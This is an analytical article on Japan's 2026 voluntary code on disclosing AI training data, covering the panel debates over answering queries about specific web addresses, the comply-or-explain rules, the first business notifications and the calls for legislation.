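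Google's disclosure covers the generative AI models and services it offers to the public in Japan. Google publishes a list of its crawlers and offers a control called Google-Extended, which lets website owners choose whether Google may use their content for purposes such as training. ABEJA, which had questioned the value of publishing an architecture, also notified the secretariat on the first day. It has made some of its training datasets public and tells people to search them, so rights holders can learn far more about those datasets than they could from an outline.

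## How businesses are asked to answer questions about specific web addresses

Principles 2 and 3 let people ask about particular web addresses, which the outline published under Principle 1 does not cover. The software group BSA wanted the secretariat to delete both principles. The secretariat kept them, but a business can decline either one if it explains why. Google declined both on the first day of notifications.

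### Who may ask and what they must supply

The table sets out the two principles as they appear in the Cabinet Office's translation of the final code. Validation data is material developers use to check a model while they build it.

| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Someone in or preparing for a lawsuit, mediation or similar proceedings to protect rights or legal interests in creative works, or that person's lawyer | Someone who generated content with the business's system or service |
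| Proof of status | Sufficient reasons to believe that the person qualifies | The output and the prompt |
| Reference information | A web address or similar detail, with the grounds for asking about it | The address of the identical or similar content, with the grounds for asking about it |
| Pledge | To use the answer only for the stated purpose | The same, and not to use it in a lawsuit, mediation or other dispute resolution |
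| Answer | Whether the training or validation data included the address, if the business can easily check | The same |
| If a provider cannot answer | The name of the developer of its model | The same |

The secretariat added the reference to creative works in August to make clear that Principle 2 concerns intellectual property. The works listed include films, music, literature, photographs, manga and computer games. Principle 2 also mentions legally protected interests, so a claim does not have to rest on copyright alone. But someone probably could not use Principle 2 to find out whether a developer trained on leaked medical records.

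A business should answer promptly but has no fixed deadline. It can charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this does not deter people from asking. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of April 23, the IFPI, the record companies' international body, wanted the code to prohibit both. One public commenter warned that fees and limits would hurt the weakest rights holders most, and another wanted the government to supply standard figures. The final code contains neither a prohibition nor any figures, so each business can set its own terms.

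Neither principle requires a business to reveal trade secrets, but the business should first consider the request sincerely and discuss it with the person who made it.

### The artist and website A

The code illustrates Principle 2 with an artist who has posted her work on website A and then finds AI output identical or similar to it. She sends the business the address of the page that shows her work and asks whether the business's crawlers covered the site's domain, or whether a third party supplied training data from it. The domain is the part of an address that identifies a whole site rather than a single page.

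The artist therefore supplies the address of a page but receives an answer about a site. A "yes" is fairly informative if website A is her own portfolio, but if it is a platform where millions of people post, the business may have collected other people's pages and not hers. Many developers of language models start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *独自日本語Webコーパス構築のための巡回クロール基盤構築*, slides about the crawler that SB Intuitions built, Ishihara (石原, 2026) notes that Common Crawl limits the number of addresses it takes from each domain. A developer could use an archive that covers the artist's platform without ever having had her page.

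She may also have posted the work after the developer collected its data. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, pointed out in April that the content at an address changes over time. The artist would also need to know the collection period, which the business should publish under Principle 1.

### The user and website B

In the example for Principle 3, a user generates an image with a service and finds a similar one on website B. The user sends the provider the generated image, the prompt, the intended use and the address of website B. The question is again whether the domain was in the data, either because the developer crawled it or someone else supplied it.

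A provider that licenses its model from a developer may not know the answer, and the user then has to ask the developer. If the developer has not accepted the code, it may not answer. One public comment proposed that the service provider be the main one to answer, so that developers would not have to deal with requests about services they do not run. This would have spared the user a second request, but the provider often would not have known the answer.

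### What the footnotes exclude

In August the secretariat added a footnote to each principle, and the English translation of both footnotes is hard to follow. On August 18, Koji Okumura, a law professor on the panel, asked whether the footnotes meant that a person could ask if a web address was in the data, but could not ask if the data contained similar content. The secretariat confirmed this reading, according to the Cabinet Office minutes.

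Rights holders, including the newspaper association, had wanted to be able to ask about specific content, not just web addresses. CODA, the anti-piracy body, argued at the April 21 hearing that the address was only a way to identify a work. It wanted the business to check honestly whether the training data contained any video or other material that included that work.

The difference matters most when copies of a work are on many sites. Suppose a developer never crawled a manga publisher's website but collected pirated copies of the publisher's manga from twenty other sites. If the publisher asks about its own site, the correct answer is "no", even though the manga is in the data. The publisher can ask about the other sites, but it has to find them first and may reach a limit on requests.

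However, CODA's version would be much harder for businesses. A business can check for an address by searching a list, but to check for a work it would have to search the data itself for copies, which may be cropped, translated or combined with other material, and it could easily miss some. The secretariat's narrower question is therefore defensible. But the code should have asked businesses to add to every "no" that the data may still contain copies from other sites, because an artist without a lawyer could easily take a "no" alone to mean that nobody had used her work.

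### Models do not store addresses

BSA told the April 21 hearing that Principles 2 and 3 were impossible to carry out. It said that developers take data from a very wide range of sources, convert billions of items into numbers and look for statistical patterns across all of them. The finished model stores these patterns as numerical values called parameters and does not contain the original data. BSA concluded that nobody could trace an output to a single web address.

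JEITA, the electronics industry association, made a similar argument two days later. It said that even if an output closely resembled the work behind a link, the company could not confirm that it had trained on that link, because it does not keep the links in a database.

JEITA's argument is first about the model and then about the company's records, while BSA's is only about the model. BSA's description of training is broadly right, but a business that kept a list of the sites it collected can answer the code's question by checking that list for the domain, without examining its model.

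Atsushi Okada tried to find out which kind of problem BSA meant. He noticed BSA's statement that models do not "necessarily" store training data, which suggested that an answer might be possible in some cases. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of April 21, BSA apologized for the confusing wording and repeated that the model does not contain the data. BSA did not tell him whether its members kept records of what they had collected.

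BSA also argued that a single address has very little influence on a model. Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor on the panel, accepted this for individual items. But he thought that a model trained on many pictures labeled "Doraemon" depends heavily on those pictures as a group, which is why the right prompt produces something like Doraemon. His point supports the rights holders' interest in training data, but it also means that if a developer collected pictures of the character from hundreds of sites, a "no" about a single address settles very little.

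Okumura asked BSA whether information about training data could at least support an analysis of the output, since a final judgment on infringement also depends on what went into the model. BSA again called this technically impossible and pointless. It wanted courts to look at the degree of similarity, the circumstances in which someone generated the output, and any evidence of independent creation. But a business would find it hard to prove independent creation without showing what it had trained its model on.

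### What a crawler leaves behind

Naohiro Furukawa, the lawyer for the AI company ABEJA, made a better technical argument by focusing on the records developers have. To collect articles from a newspaper, he said, a developer gives the crawler the address of the front page, and the crawler follows the links from there and downloads what it finds. The developer therefore has a list of front pages but not of the articles. As far as Furukawa knew, ordinary crawlers do not automatically log every address they download from, and ABEJA's side knew of no system that linked each address to the downloaded content.

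Atsushi Okada then asked whether a developer could at least confirm that it had pointed its crawler at a particular top-level site. Furukawa replied that this was technically possible, but that the answer might reveal know-how. Both of the code's examples are questions about a domain, and Furukawa opposed both principles, so his concession is the best evidence that the examples are workable.

A list of front pages is not always a complete answer, because a crawler that follows links between sites will reach domains that were never on the list. Tamura suggested that businesses could give rougher answers in such cases. For example, a developer that collects from the web in general could reply that a site was probably included, and another could reply that it had stopped collecting before a certain date. Furukawa thought such answers were possible where the developer had the information. JEITA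 would not name a level of detail that its members could manage, because each would still have to publish a page for every model and set up a contact point.

Tatsuhiro Ueno, a copyright scholar on the panel, asked about individual pages. Furukawa confirmed that developers could not reconstruct past crawls if they had kept no logs. They could write a program to save addresses in the future, but he warned that the list would take up a lot of server space and include pages the developer never used. Furukawa said a developer might delete half of what it downloads, such as pages on a newspaper's site that are not articles, so it would have to record the deletions too.

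Ishihara describes the usual crawler as a loop that fetches a page, analyzes it and adds new addresses to a queue. The crawler has each address at some point, and the developer decides whether to keep it. A list of addresses is far smaller than the pages, so storage seems a weak reason not to keep one. Furukawa's point about deleted pages is harder to answer, because a developer may know that it downloaded an article but not whether it used the article for training.

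The code deals with missing records by limiting both principles to information that the business can easily access and check. The IFPI wanted the secretariat to remove this limit and ensure that rights holders could obtain complete records of training data. One public commenter instead wanted a clear statement that a business may answer "unknown" if it has no logs or if checking would be very expensive. The secretariat kept the limit and added in August that a business can explain, with the necessary grounds, that an answer is technically impossible.

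This gives businesses a bad incentive, because they have fewer questions to answer if they record less. The request in Principle 1 to keep training logs should help, but it does not specify that the logs should include addresses.

### Why answer someone who may sue?

The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) was more worried about businesses' willingness to answer than about their ability to do so. A rights holder who uses Principle 2 is preparing for legal proceedings, often against the business that receives the request. JIPA did not expect a business to volunteer information that could hurt its own case. Atsushi Okada had raised the problem in December and was still doubtful on August 18.

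The secretariat replied that the AI business would not always be the defendant. A rights holder might sue the user who generated an image, for instance, and the business would then have less to lose by answering. The secretariat also mentioned lawsuits abroad in which AI businesses had disclosed information without a formal discovery procedure, but did not name any.

A business that did not use the site also has a good reason to answer, since a "no" may persuade the rights holder to drop the matter. But if businesses answered only when they could say "no", people would soon treat every refusal as a "yes". A business can avoid this by refusing to answer anyone, as a careful lawyer would probably advise. JIPA's objection is therefore strong in the cases that matter most to rights holders, where the business did use the site and expects to be sued.

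Furukawa of ABEJA said that many start-ups have no one with legal training, yet they would have to decide whether the person asking owned the copyright and needed the information. An owner might not need it if, for example, an output resembled the work so closely that the owner could prove the case without any training data.

Tamura asked whether a business could check such requests lightly and reject only people who were clearly not rights holders. Furukawa did not think so, because a conscientious company would ask for some proof of ownership, and by accepting one person as the owner it would in effect reject anyone else who claimed the same work.

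This last concern seems exaggerated. The person asking only has to give reasonable grounds for qualifying, and an answer about a domain does not settle who owns the work. A business could give the same answer to two people who both claim the same work. Under the code, the business also doesn't have to decide whether the information is necessary as evidence. But reading the requests and checking the records would take time, and a start-up would struggle to handle hundreds of even simple requests.

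### Court procedures and the cost of evidence

The code refers to two existing ways to obtain evidence under Japanese law. Under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure, one party to a lawsuit can send written questions to the other. Under Article 221, a party can ask the court to order someone to produce documents. Critics of Principle 2 also pointed to inquiries that a party can make before suing and that lawyers can make through their bar association under the Attorneys Act.

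ABEJA preferred these procedures because a court or bar association decides whether the information is necessary, and the business only has to answer. Furukawa also asked why copyright owners should have an extra way to get evidence when people with claims about injury or death do not. He noted that claimants around the world had sued AI companies without first seeing their training data.

These arguments would be strong against a legal duty to disclose, but they are weaker against a request that a business can decline. The foreign lawsuits show that some claimants can sue without disclosure, but the court records do not include those who could not afford to sue without it.

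Furukawa's other legal argument relied on Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which normally allows AI training without permission. He reasoned that at the training stage a novel deserves no more protection than measurements from a sensor, so it was unfair to require disclosure only for copyrighted works. But Article 30-4 does not excuse infringing output. A novelist whose text reappears in an output may need to show that the developer used the novel, even if the training was lawful.

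The newspaper association's reply focused on the cost of collecting and analyzing evidence, which had been high even before three of its members sued Perplexity. The association argued that rights holders also bear a cost when they request disclosure, so they were unlikely to ask about everything. It added that more openness could lead to licenses, which would save both sides money.

Atsushi Okada had also asked the association why businesses would cooperate with a voluntary code if procedures with the force of law did not produce enough evidence. The association returned to the cost of the early work but had no real answer.

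The lawsuits also show two limits of Principle 2, the first of which is timing. The newspapers want information while they are still choosing which businesses to investigate, but a person can use Principle 2 only when already "preparing" for proceedings. The association wanted "preparing" to include considering a lawsuit. One public comment likewise argued that rights holders need disclosure before they start preparing, since proceedings take so much work. The final code does not define the word, so a strict business could ask for a lawyer's letter, which a newspaper with ten suspects and no decision to sue may not have.

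The second limit concerns AI search services, which can use articles without training a model on them. The secretariat added retrieval data to Principle 1, but Principle 2 still refers only to data "used for training or validation purposes", so it is unclear whether a newspaper could use Principle 2 to ask which sites a search service retrieves from. The newspapers' evidence may therefore support Principle 1 better than Principle 2.

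### The ban on using answers in litigation

Users who ask under Principle 3 have to pledge not to use the answer in legal proceedings. The secretariat added this requirement in December 2025 to stop rights holders from using Principle 3 to get around the conditions of Principle 2.

One public commenter found the pledge incomprehensible and asked whether people would have to stay silent in court even if an answer revealed that a business had trained on pirated copies, leaked material or child sexual abuse images. The pledge does seem too broad for such cases, but it restricts only the person who made it, and a work's owner could still make a separate request under Principle 2.

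A user who receives a complaint from a copyright owner is in a worse position. Furukawa told the April 23 hearing that such a user did not need Principle 3, because they were already in a dispute and Principle 2 dealt with disputes. Ueno doubted this because he understood Principle 2 to be for people whose rights had been infringed, not those accused of infringement. Furukawa agreed and said he had meant that the user could ask a court to rule that there was no infringement, and use the existing procedures there.

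The accused user has no good option under the code, because Ueno's reading excludes the user from Principle 2 and the pledge prevents the user from relying on an answer under Principle 3. The secretariat would have done better to write a narrower pledge that prohibited people from using the answer to bring a claim but allowed them to use it in their own defense. Rights holders would still have been unable to get around Principle 2.

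In the August draft, a note advising businesses to consider their litigation strategy appeared only under Principle 2. The final code also includes it under Principle 3, where it makes little sense because users have already promised not to use the answers in litigation.

### Would a cautious user ask?

ABEJA doubted that anyone would use Principle 3, because a user who notices that an image resembles an existing one can discard it and generate another. Furukawa could not imagine a user who saw the resemblance but still wanted to publish the image on the chance that the AI had not relied on the earlier work. One public commenter made almost the same argument, but accepted that a few users might publish anyway. JEITA added that users should bear the burden of checking the output because they benefit from it.

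Another commenter thought Principle 3 could help people avoid accidental infringement and publish their work with confidence. This is right in theory, because infringement requires reliance as well as similarity, so a user who knew that a similar existing work was not in the training data would be in a stronger position.

But Principle 3 cannot give the user that assurance. The answer concerns only website B, and the developer may have collected the same picture from another site. A careful user who would discard the image after a "yes" should therefore not feel safe after a "no". The principle might help a company that has already printed a logo and then finds something like it on an obscure website, because there are probably few other copies and replacing the logo would be expensive. For most people who generate pictures, ABEJA's advice to make another one is better.

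Tamura objected on legal grounds and thought the code could do without Principle 3. Japanese courts usually infer reliance from close similarity, he explained, so the person accused of infringement has to show independent creation. A copyright owner therefore has little need to know which of many Doraemon pictures a developer used.

He viewed Principle 2 differently. Some evidence that the developer had access to a work strengthens the inference, so a general answer about a site could be useful. Such an answer could also help the business, because proof that it had stopped collecting data before a work appeared, or had used only one particular dataset, would be evidence against reliance. JEITA opposed both principles and was not persuaded that businesses should bear a heavy burden just to strengthen the inference.

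Tamura's argument works well for copyright owners, but Principle 3 is for users. If a court infers reliance from similarity, the user has to disprove it. Information about the training data could help, but the pledge prevents the user from using it. Tamura was probably right that the code did not need Principle 3 as the secretariat had written it, but the principle would have had a clearer purpose without the full ban on litigation.

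### Why both principles survived

By the end of the April hearings, the secretariat had received compromise proposals as well as calls to delete both principles. JIPA suggested limiting Principle 3 to protecting users and considering merging it with Principle 2. Tamura's comments pointed toward keeping only Principle 2. The book and magazine publishers wanted to keep both because the principles would help establish infringement. The broadcasters and the recording industry also supported both.

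On August 18 the secretariat described both principles as a way for the parties to deal with each other constructively outside the courts. It said the government might have to consider legislation if this did not work. It did not respond to Tamura's argument against Principle 3 in particular, and he did not raise it again at that meeting.

The two principles probably survived mainly because of the comply-or-explain method, which lets a business decline principles it considers unworkable. The August changes also made it easier to decline, because they gave AI businesses clearer grounds for not answering questions that rights holders can still ask. Besides the footnotes and the clauses on sensitive information and technical impossibility, the secretariat added a passage to each principle acknowledging that the principle was incomplete and that some businesses might be unable to do everything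 in it.

Atsushi Okada accepted this as a first step but wanted the secretariat to frequently review how the principles worked in practice. Okumura's request for more sample explanations also covered Principles 2 and 3.

### Google, ABEJA and SB Intuitions

The businesses that notified the secretariat on October 26, 2026, were SB Intuitions, Google, ABEJA, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. The table shows how Akinai described three of the responses to Principles 2 and 3.

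| Business | Response | Reasons or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Declines both | Its models do not store the original data or addresses. It has no mechanism for reliably telling outsiders whether it used a specific address. Disclosure could reveal trade secrets or security information. |
| ABEJA | Declines both | It does not hold the crawled addresses for its training datasets. |
| SB Intuitions | Answers both | It will answer as far as it considers reasonable, given the state of its records. |

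Google said that disclosure by web address did not reflect "current technical reality". Its first reason is the same as BSA's and is weak for the same reason: a business can check a list without looking inside the model. Its second reason is more relevant, but a company without a system for answering outsiders can still have records of what it collected. Google has indexed the web for decades, so it can probably find out whether it crawled a domain more easily than most businesses can, though it might have trouble establishing which of the crawled pages it used for training.

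Under the code, a business that reports having no system for answering requests should also say when it expects to have one. Google gave no date, but it could reply that its obstacle is technical and that the code accepts technical impossibility as an explanation. The secretariat does not check such explanations, so the artist in the code's example would have no one else to ask. She could use Google's published controls to keep her website out of future training, but she would not learn whether Google had already used it.

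ABEJA's reason, which concerns its records, is easier to accept, but it applies to fewer cases than it first appears. Furukawa had told the panel that a developer could technically confirm whether a top-level site was on its crawling list. ABEJA may not have such a list if it used ready-made datasets that other organizations had collected. For the datasets ABEJA has made public, searching them may be more useful than getting a reply about a domain.

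SB Intuitions will tell rights holders whether a web address they ask about was in its training or validation data or among the sources of that data. Users can ask the same about an address whose content resembles the output they received. The company has published a policy on what its answers cover and how long they should take, and it accepts requests through a form on its website.

SB Intuitions' promise leaves it much freedom, since the company decides what is reasonable and can point to gaps in its records. But it runs its own crawler and develops its own language models, so it faces many of the difficulties Furukawa described. Its willingness to answer makes it hard to argue that developers in general cannot follow Principles 2 and 3.

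## How voluntary the code is

No law requires businesses to accept the code, and those that do can still decline a principle if they publish their reasons. The secretariat relied on publicity to get businesses to take part. Industry associations feared that publicity and links to government programs would make the code compulsory in practice. Rights holders worried that large foreign companies would ignore the code or use explanations to avoid following it.

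### The statement on legal force

The consultation draft never stated plainly that it had no legal force. The Cabinet Office's English translation contains only a narrower assurance that businesses would not have to disclose their own information, such as trade secrets. In April, BSA asked the panel to add statements that the code was a reference guideline without legal force and that it did not affect the copyright exceptions that allow AI training.

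The secretariat granted the first request. The August draft states that the code is not legally binding and that the government hopes businesses which understand and accept it will act accordingly. The draft contains nothing on the copyright exceptions, but BSA lost little by this because a voluntary code cannot narrow an act of parliament. On August 20, BSA called the new statement a positive improvement.

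The secretariat used the same reasoning to soften the call for yearly updates. The consultation draft called for a review of every item each year, while the August draft calls for one "in principle" each year. Counsellor Fukuda told the panel on August 18 that the change took account of the code's lack of legal force, according to the Cabinet Office minutes.

### A list that nobody checks

The secretariat publishes a list of the businesses that have notified it, with links to their disclosures, but does not check the disclosures. It also works with ministries and industry associations to encourage other businesses to join.

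Masayuki Watanabe, the lawyer who advised software contractors on the code's scope, began his seminar slides with this list. In his view, companies cannot ignore the code even though it has no penalties, because the market and their trading partners can see from the list who has accepted it. He advised companies to prepare to be asked what they could explain, not only whether they had broken the law.

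One public comment went further, arguing that the list made the code no different from compulsory regulation and calling for an ordinary guideline without "comply or explain". That argument overstates the pressure on many businesses. A company that sells AI to large Japanese firms may lose a contract if a customer's legal department expects to find it on the list. The provider of a chatbot with millions of private users runs less risk, since few of them will ever check the list.

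Customers also learn little from the list itself, because the August draft provides only for names and links. As Akinai reported, anyone can use the list to read each company's disclosures. But customers have to open those disclosures to learn that SB Intuitions answers questions about web addresses and Google does not.

Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor on the panel, suggested a remedy in April. The list would include businesses that gave reasonable explanations, and those that gave unreasonable ones would not count as following the code. He admitted that reasonableness might be hard to judge. His proposal would have made a place on the list more meaningful, but someone would have had to assess companies' claims about their technology and records, which the code gives the secretariat no power to inspect. The secretariat's refusal to review disclosures is therefore understandable, but it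 leaves the checking to customers, journalists and rights holders, who also lack that power.

The secretariat's summary of public comments also includes a request for a way to deal with false declarations. The August draft adds only that procedures under other laws remain available. Its example is a law that helps people identify whoever posted infringing material on social media. That law has little to do with a business that misdescribes its training data.

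JIPA, the intellectual property association, wanted companies to be able to register a single line of business or AI system. The August draft still refers to a list of businesses, but SB Intuitions named the models for which it accepted the code, so companies seem to have some freedom in practice to choose what they apply the code to.

### The deleted passage on government incentives

Industry was most worried by a passage near the end of the consultation draft, which stated that the government was expected to evaluate businesses' disclosures and efforts and to provide "certain incentives" in its projects and systems. The passage gave no examples, but BSA took the incentives to include public procurement and told the panel that the passage had caused a stir among AI companies. JEITA, the electronics industry association, concluded that the code could be strongly binding in practice, according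 to the minutes of April 23.

The passage also fitted poorly with the rest of the draft. It had the government evaluating the disclosures before rewarding anyone, but the secretariat would not review the notifications.

Industry did not oppose rewards in principle. Panel members from AI companies had raised the idea of extra points in public tenders in November 2025, and Masaaki Fukuda, whose company develops AI, still wanted incentives in April. The newspaper association wanted the government to include the code in its conditions for subsidies. Such rewards appeal to companies that expect to comply, but competitors that are unable to comply see them more as penalties.

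The secretariat removed this passage, the clearest link between the code and public money, from the August draft. Counsellor Fukuda did not mention the deletion when he took the panel through the main amendments on August 18, although he pointed out the new statement on other legal procedures in the same part of the text.

The deletion does not prevent a ministry from using the list in a tender. Yosuke Okada, who heads the AI company ABEJA, was still worried about this on August 18 and asked the government to make sure the code did not become an excessive burden in public tenders or in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's review of companies seeking to list their shares. The secretariat gave no assurance. Promising to keep the code out of tenders would have met industry's objection but given up one of the few real rewards the government could offer.

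### What counts as an explanation

Under the general rule, a business may decline a principle that it considers inappropriate in its own circumstances, provided it explains why clearly enough for users and rights holders to understand. More specific rules cover some of the reasons businesses are likely to give. The table shows how the August draft and the secretariat's answers to the panel treat those reasons.

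| Reason | Does it count? | Position in the consultation draft |
|---|---|---|
| An answer under Principle 2 or 3 is technically impossible | Yes, with the necessary grounds | No rule |
| Disclosure would reveal trade secrets or harm safety or security | Yes, as a separate reason | Protection for the business's own information, including trade secrets |
| The business has no system for answering requests | Only with a date for completing one | Same |
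| A contract or the terms of use limit disclosure | Only with the reason for that limit | Same |
| Compliance costs money | Not on its own, according to the secretariat | No rule |

The rule on missing systems applies to Principles 2 and 3. A business can consider its size when it sets the date for having a system in place, but the code sets no latest date, so the business could promise a system in five years. The yearly updates would at least let readers see whether the business kept postponing it.

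The rule on terms of use applies to businesses that accept the code but limit it in those terms. For example, if the owner of an image generator accepts Principle 3 but its terms restrict answers to corporate customers, the owner has to explain the restriction and cannot just quote the clause.

Both of these rules date from before the public comment. Most of what the secretariat added afterwards made it easier to decline a principle. Besides the clause on technical impossibility, the August draft acknowledges that a principle may not match "technical reality", and Google later used almost the same phrase in its refusal. The final code does put more substance around what it means to explain, as Sekiguchi (2026) wrote in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, but much of it consists of reasons that businesses can give for declining a principle. The main exception is the rule that a business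 must give reasons for any gaps in its disclosures under Principle 1.

Yosuke Okada asked on August 18 whether a business could cite a trade secret as grounds for calling an answer technically impossible. The secretariat said it could not, and that a business wanting to protect a secret should rely on the separate clause about sensitive information. Okada was satisfied that either reason would count as an explanation.

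The distinction matters more to the person asking. A newspaper told "we cannot find out" may have no reason to pursue the question, whereas "we cannot tell you because it is secret" suggests that the business has the information. A business preparing for a lawsuit would probably prefer the first answer, and the need for grounds is the only thing in the code that discourages it from giving that answer without justification.

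Commenters proposed both stricter and looser tests. One wanted the government to bar a service until its owner had given an adequate explanation. Another wanted the yearly review to include steps toward following the principle, so that a business could not keep giving the same explanation forever. The secretariat adopted neither. The second would have been a modest and useful addition, since many of the technical obstacles concern records that a business could start keeping.

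One commenter wanted guidelines to recognize technical constraints and excessive workload as legitimate reasons for not complying. The secretariat accepted only technical constraints, and under the August text they must make compliance impossible. In January, the Japan Association of New Economy had complained that the standard for explanations was unclear and asked for good examples of both complying and explaining. The August specimens still contain only one sample explanation.

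### Can a small firm plead cost?

On August 18, Kiyoshi Shin, a panel member who spoke for start-ups, said that answering requests properly would be fairly heavy work. He asked how far a small business could cite a lack of money as a reason for not doing it. He also asked how much the secretariat would expect from businesses of different sizes.

The secretariat replied that the clause on technical impossibility covered only technical impossibility, and that it would find it difficult to accept cost alone as an explanation. It said businesses already have to meet various social norms and should cover the expense from their profits as part of a sound business model.

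The secretariat then allowed for a possible exception if the necessary technology were so expensive that only a few businesses could use it, because access might be practically impossible for the rest. It treated this as separate from the question of cost and left each business to judge its own case. Shin asked whether an ecosystem was expected to grow up around the code as it became established, and the secretariat agreed that this was part of the idea. For example, if other companies began to sell tools for keeping crawl records, a start-up would not have to build its own.

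The answer is stricter than the code's text. The general rule lets a business decline to follow a principle because of its own circumstances, and it does not exclude financial ones. Under Principles 2 and 3, businesses may also consider cost when deciding how to respond to requests, and may charge fees. The most sensible reading is that proving technical impossibility automatically counts as an explanation, while a business that cites cost still has to persuade its readers.

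A ten-person company could therefore publish an estimate of the work involved and offer to answer a few requests a month. This would be more convincing than simply stating that it cannot afford to comply, but the secretariat would not reject either explanation, because it does not review them. The company would remain on the list, and its answer to Shin would matter only if customers or rights holders held it to that answer.

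### Why the open-source exception disappeared

The consultation draft kept the exception that let some businesses using open-source software provide license details instead of making a disclosure. The exception covered all three principles.

Both sides criticized the open-source exception. Rights holders feared a loophole, since a license sets out what people may do with a model but need not include information about its training data. The IFPI, the record companies' international body, pointed out that open-source developers in the EU still have to keep and disclose that information. JIPA, whose members include AI businesses, also thought it unfair for a company to escape the principles simply because it used open-source software. Another commenter in the summary objected instead that the exception was too limited to reduce the burden much.

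The secretariat responded by deleting the exception. This satisfied those who considered it too generous but gave nothing to those who wanted more relief.

The deletion was still reasonable. The exception was for businesses that could neither disclose nor explain, but a company can presumably explain that someone else trained its model. It can say that it downloaded the model, name the developer and add that the developer has not published the training data, which would be more useful than a copy of the license.

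Open-source licenses remain relevant to Principle 1. The August specimens include a sample entry on the license users must accept, but this entry now accompanies the other disclosures instead of replacing them. A company that retrains an open model on its own images can therefore no longer cite the original license to avoid describing those images.

### Honest domestic firms and large foreign ones

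Businesses that expected to follow the code were more afraid that it would become mandatory in practice. According to the minutes of April 21, Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer on the panel, noted that many Japanese AI businesses had commented on the draft as if they would comply. He was much less sure about the large foreign ones, which he said might accept the code and then use formal explanations to avoid doing much. Fukui thought this could harm fair competition and leave foreign companies in control of data and of how risks are handled.

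Shin similarly worried that Japanese companies would bear the cost alone. The broadcasters told the April 23 hearing that the code had no legal force, that nobody would review disclosures, and that it relied heavily on businesses' goodwill. They did not want only conscientious companies to carry the burden. JEITA agreed that the cost would fall on the most earnest businesses but used this to argue against the draft, whereas the broadcasters wanted to start using the code and then make it more effective.

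Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that many Japanese users welcomed the effort to prevent infringement, but others doubted that major overseas companies would comply without enforcement or penalties.

Foreign companies do not always ignore Japanese rules deliberately. The newspaper association said some AI businesses it had talked to did not know about the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance on AI and copyright. Others, especially foreign ones, knew about it but were unsure whether Japanese law applied to them. A code that expressly covers services offered to Japan could help with both problems if the government publicizes it abroad. The code would do little to persuade a company that understands it but sees no advantage in following it.

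A business can also avoid explaining itself by never accepting the code. The comply-or-explain approach applies only to businesses on the list, and the secretariat does not ask others for reasons. Oddly, Google faces criticism for declining two principles, while a company that never notifies the secretariat has published nothing to criticize. One public comment asked for measures to keep the code fair to businesses that comply when others only explain or do neither. The August draft contains no such measures beyond the list.

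The first notifications only partly support Fukui's concern. Google was the only large foreign company among the first five businesses, and OpenAI was not on the list. But ABEJA, a Japanese company, declined the same two principles as Google. Five notifications on one day are too few to show how foreign businesses will behave.

### Calls for legislation

At the April hearings, the newspaper association asked the government to consider legislation quickly if businesses that did not follow the code failed to improve. It was willing to see how well a voluntary code worked first, as were CODA and the recording industry.

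Fukui wanted to discuss the law without waiting for the code to fail. He urged the panel to continue examining rewards and penalties, and thought that even minimal amendments could make the code far more effective. In the summary of public comments, one commenter wanted the code to be compulsory from the start, and another wanted work on legislation to begin if a certain number of businesses did not follow it.

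Industry feared that the code would become law. JIPA wanted to keep the voluntary approach because generative AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Shin was very concerned that the government might legislate soon after the code took effect. Their concern is understandable, since the detailed answers a start-up publishes now could help set the minimum that a later law requires. But an industry that wants to avoid legislation also has a good reason to make the voluntary code work.

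The secretariat told the panel on August 18 that legislation remained possible if Principles 2 and 3 did not work. The August draft is vaguer, providing for "appropriate" action, including revision of the code, in light of businesses' responses, the code's effectiveness and international developments. It does not mention legislation, although its wording does not rule it out.

Neither the draft nor the secretariat set a test for failure, such as a minimum number of large developers on the list or a maximum share of unanswered requests. The secretariat does not collect information on how businesses handle requests under the notification procedure, so it would have to learn about refusals another way. Without such a test, rights holders could call the code a failure after a year while industry asked for more time, and each side could be right by its own standards.

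Two days after the August meeting, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, published *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), which called the code a gutted regulation that strongly reflected businesses' wishes. The article criticized the code's lack of legal force and penalties, and noted that all three principles came with the assurance about sensitive information.

The newspaper was right that many of the August changes favored AI businesses. But the secretariat did not remove any penalties, because it had never proposed them. It also made two changes that rights holders could welcome, deleting the open-source exception and requiring reasons for gaps in disclosures. The code is more fairly described as weak from the beginning than as "gutted", except for the passage on incentives, the one part of the consultation draft that might have given businesses a financial reason to comply.

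### The planned revision of the AI act

The government has since proposed penalties for AI businesses, but to improve cybersecurity rather than protect intellectual property. On November 27, 2026, its AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the 2025 AI act, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would strengthen the state's authority and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. The government wants to finalize the bill early and submit it to parliament.

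The short Jiji report does not mention the code, training data or copyright. It gives no sign that the revision would make the three principles compulsory, although the outline may contain provisions that Jiji left out. A duty to prevent cyberattacks would not force a company to say whether it trained on a newspaper's website.

The revision could still weaken the argument for a voluntary code. The panel chose such a code in 2025 partly because the AI act had no penalties comparable to the EU's. If parliament adds penalties for other purposes, that reason becomes weaker, and supporters of a law on training data could ask to amend an act that already has penalties. The existing act also allows the government to investigate AI businesses and give them guidance. If these powers are strengthened, they might apply to a business that conceals its training data, but only if the final bill extends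 them beyond cybersecurity.

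## The panel's approval on August 18 and the government's adoption on August 25

The panel's thirteenth meeting took place online on August 18, 2026, and the code was the only item on the agenda. The secretariat had scheduled two hours, but the panel finished in one. Nobody opposed the amended draft, and the government adopted the code on August 25 with small changes in wording.

### One hour on August 18

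Five members were absent, according to the Cabinet Office minutes: Naoaki Okazaki, Yohei Sadoshima, Taro Nakahara, Kensaku Fukui and Masaaki Fukuda. Fukui and Sadoshima would probably have spoken for rights holders, because Fukui had argued for minimum legal duties since December and Sadoshima runs an agency for creators. Seven members spoke besides the chair, and none asked for stronger duties on AI businesses.

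Counsellor Fukuda went through the draft page by page on a shared screen, with the amendments marked in red. He mentioned that the secretariat had also changed the sample disclosures, which businesses were to use as a reference form, but he did not explain what had changed.

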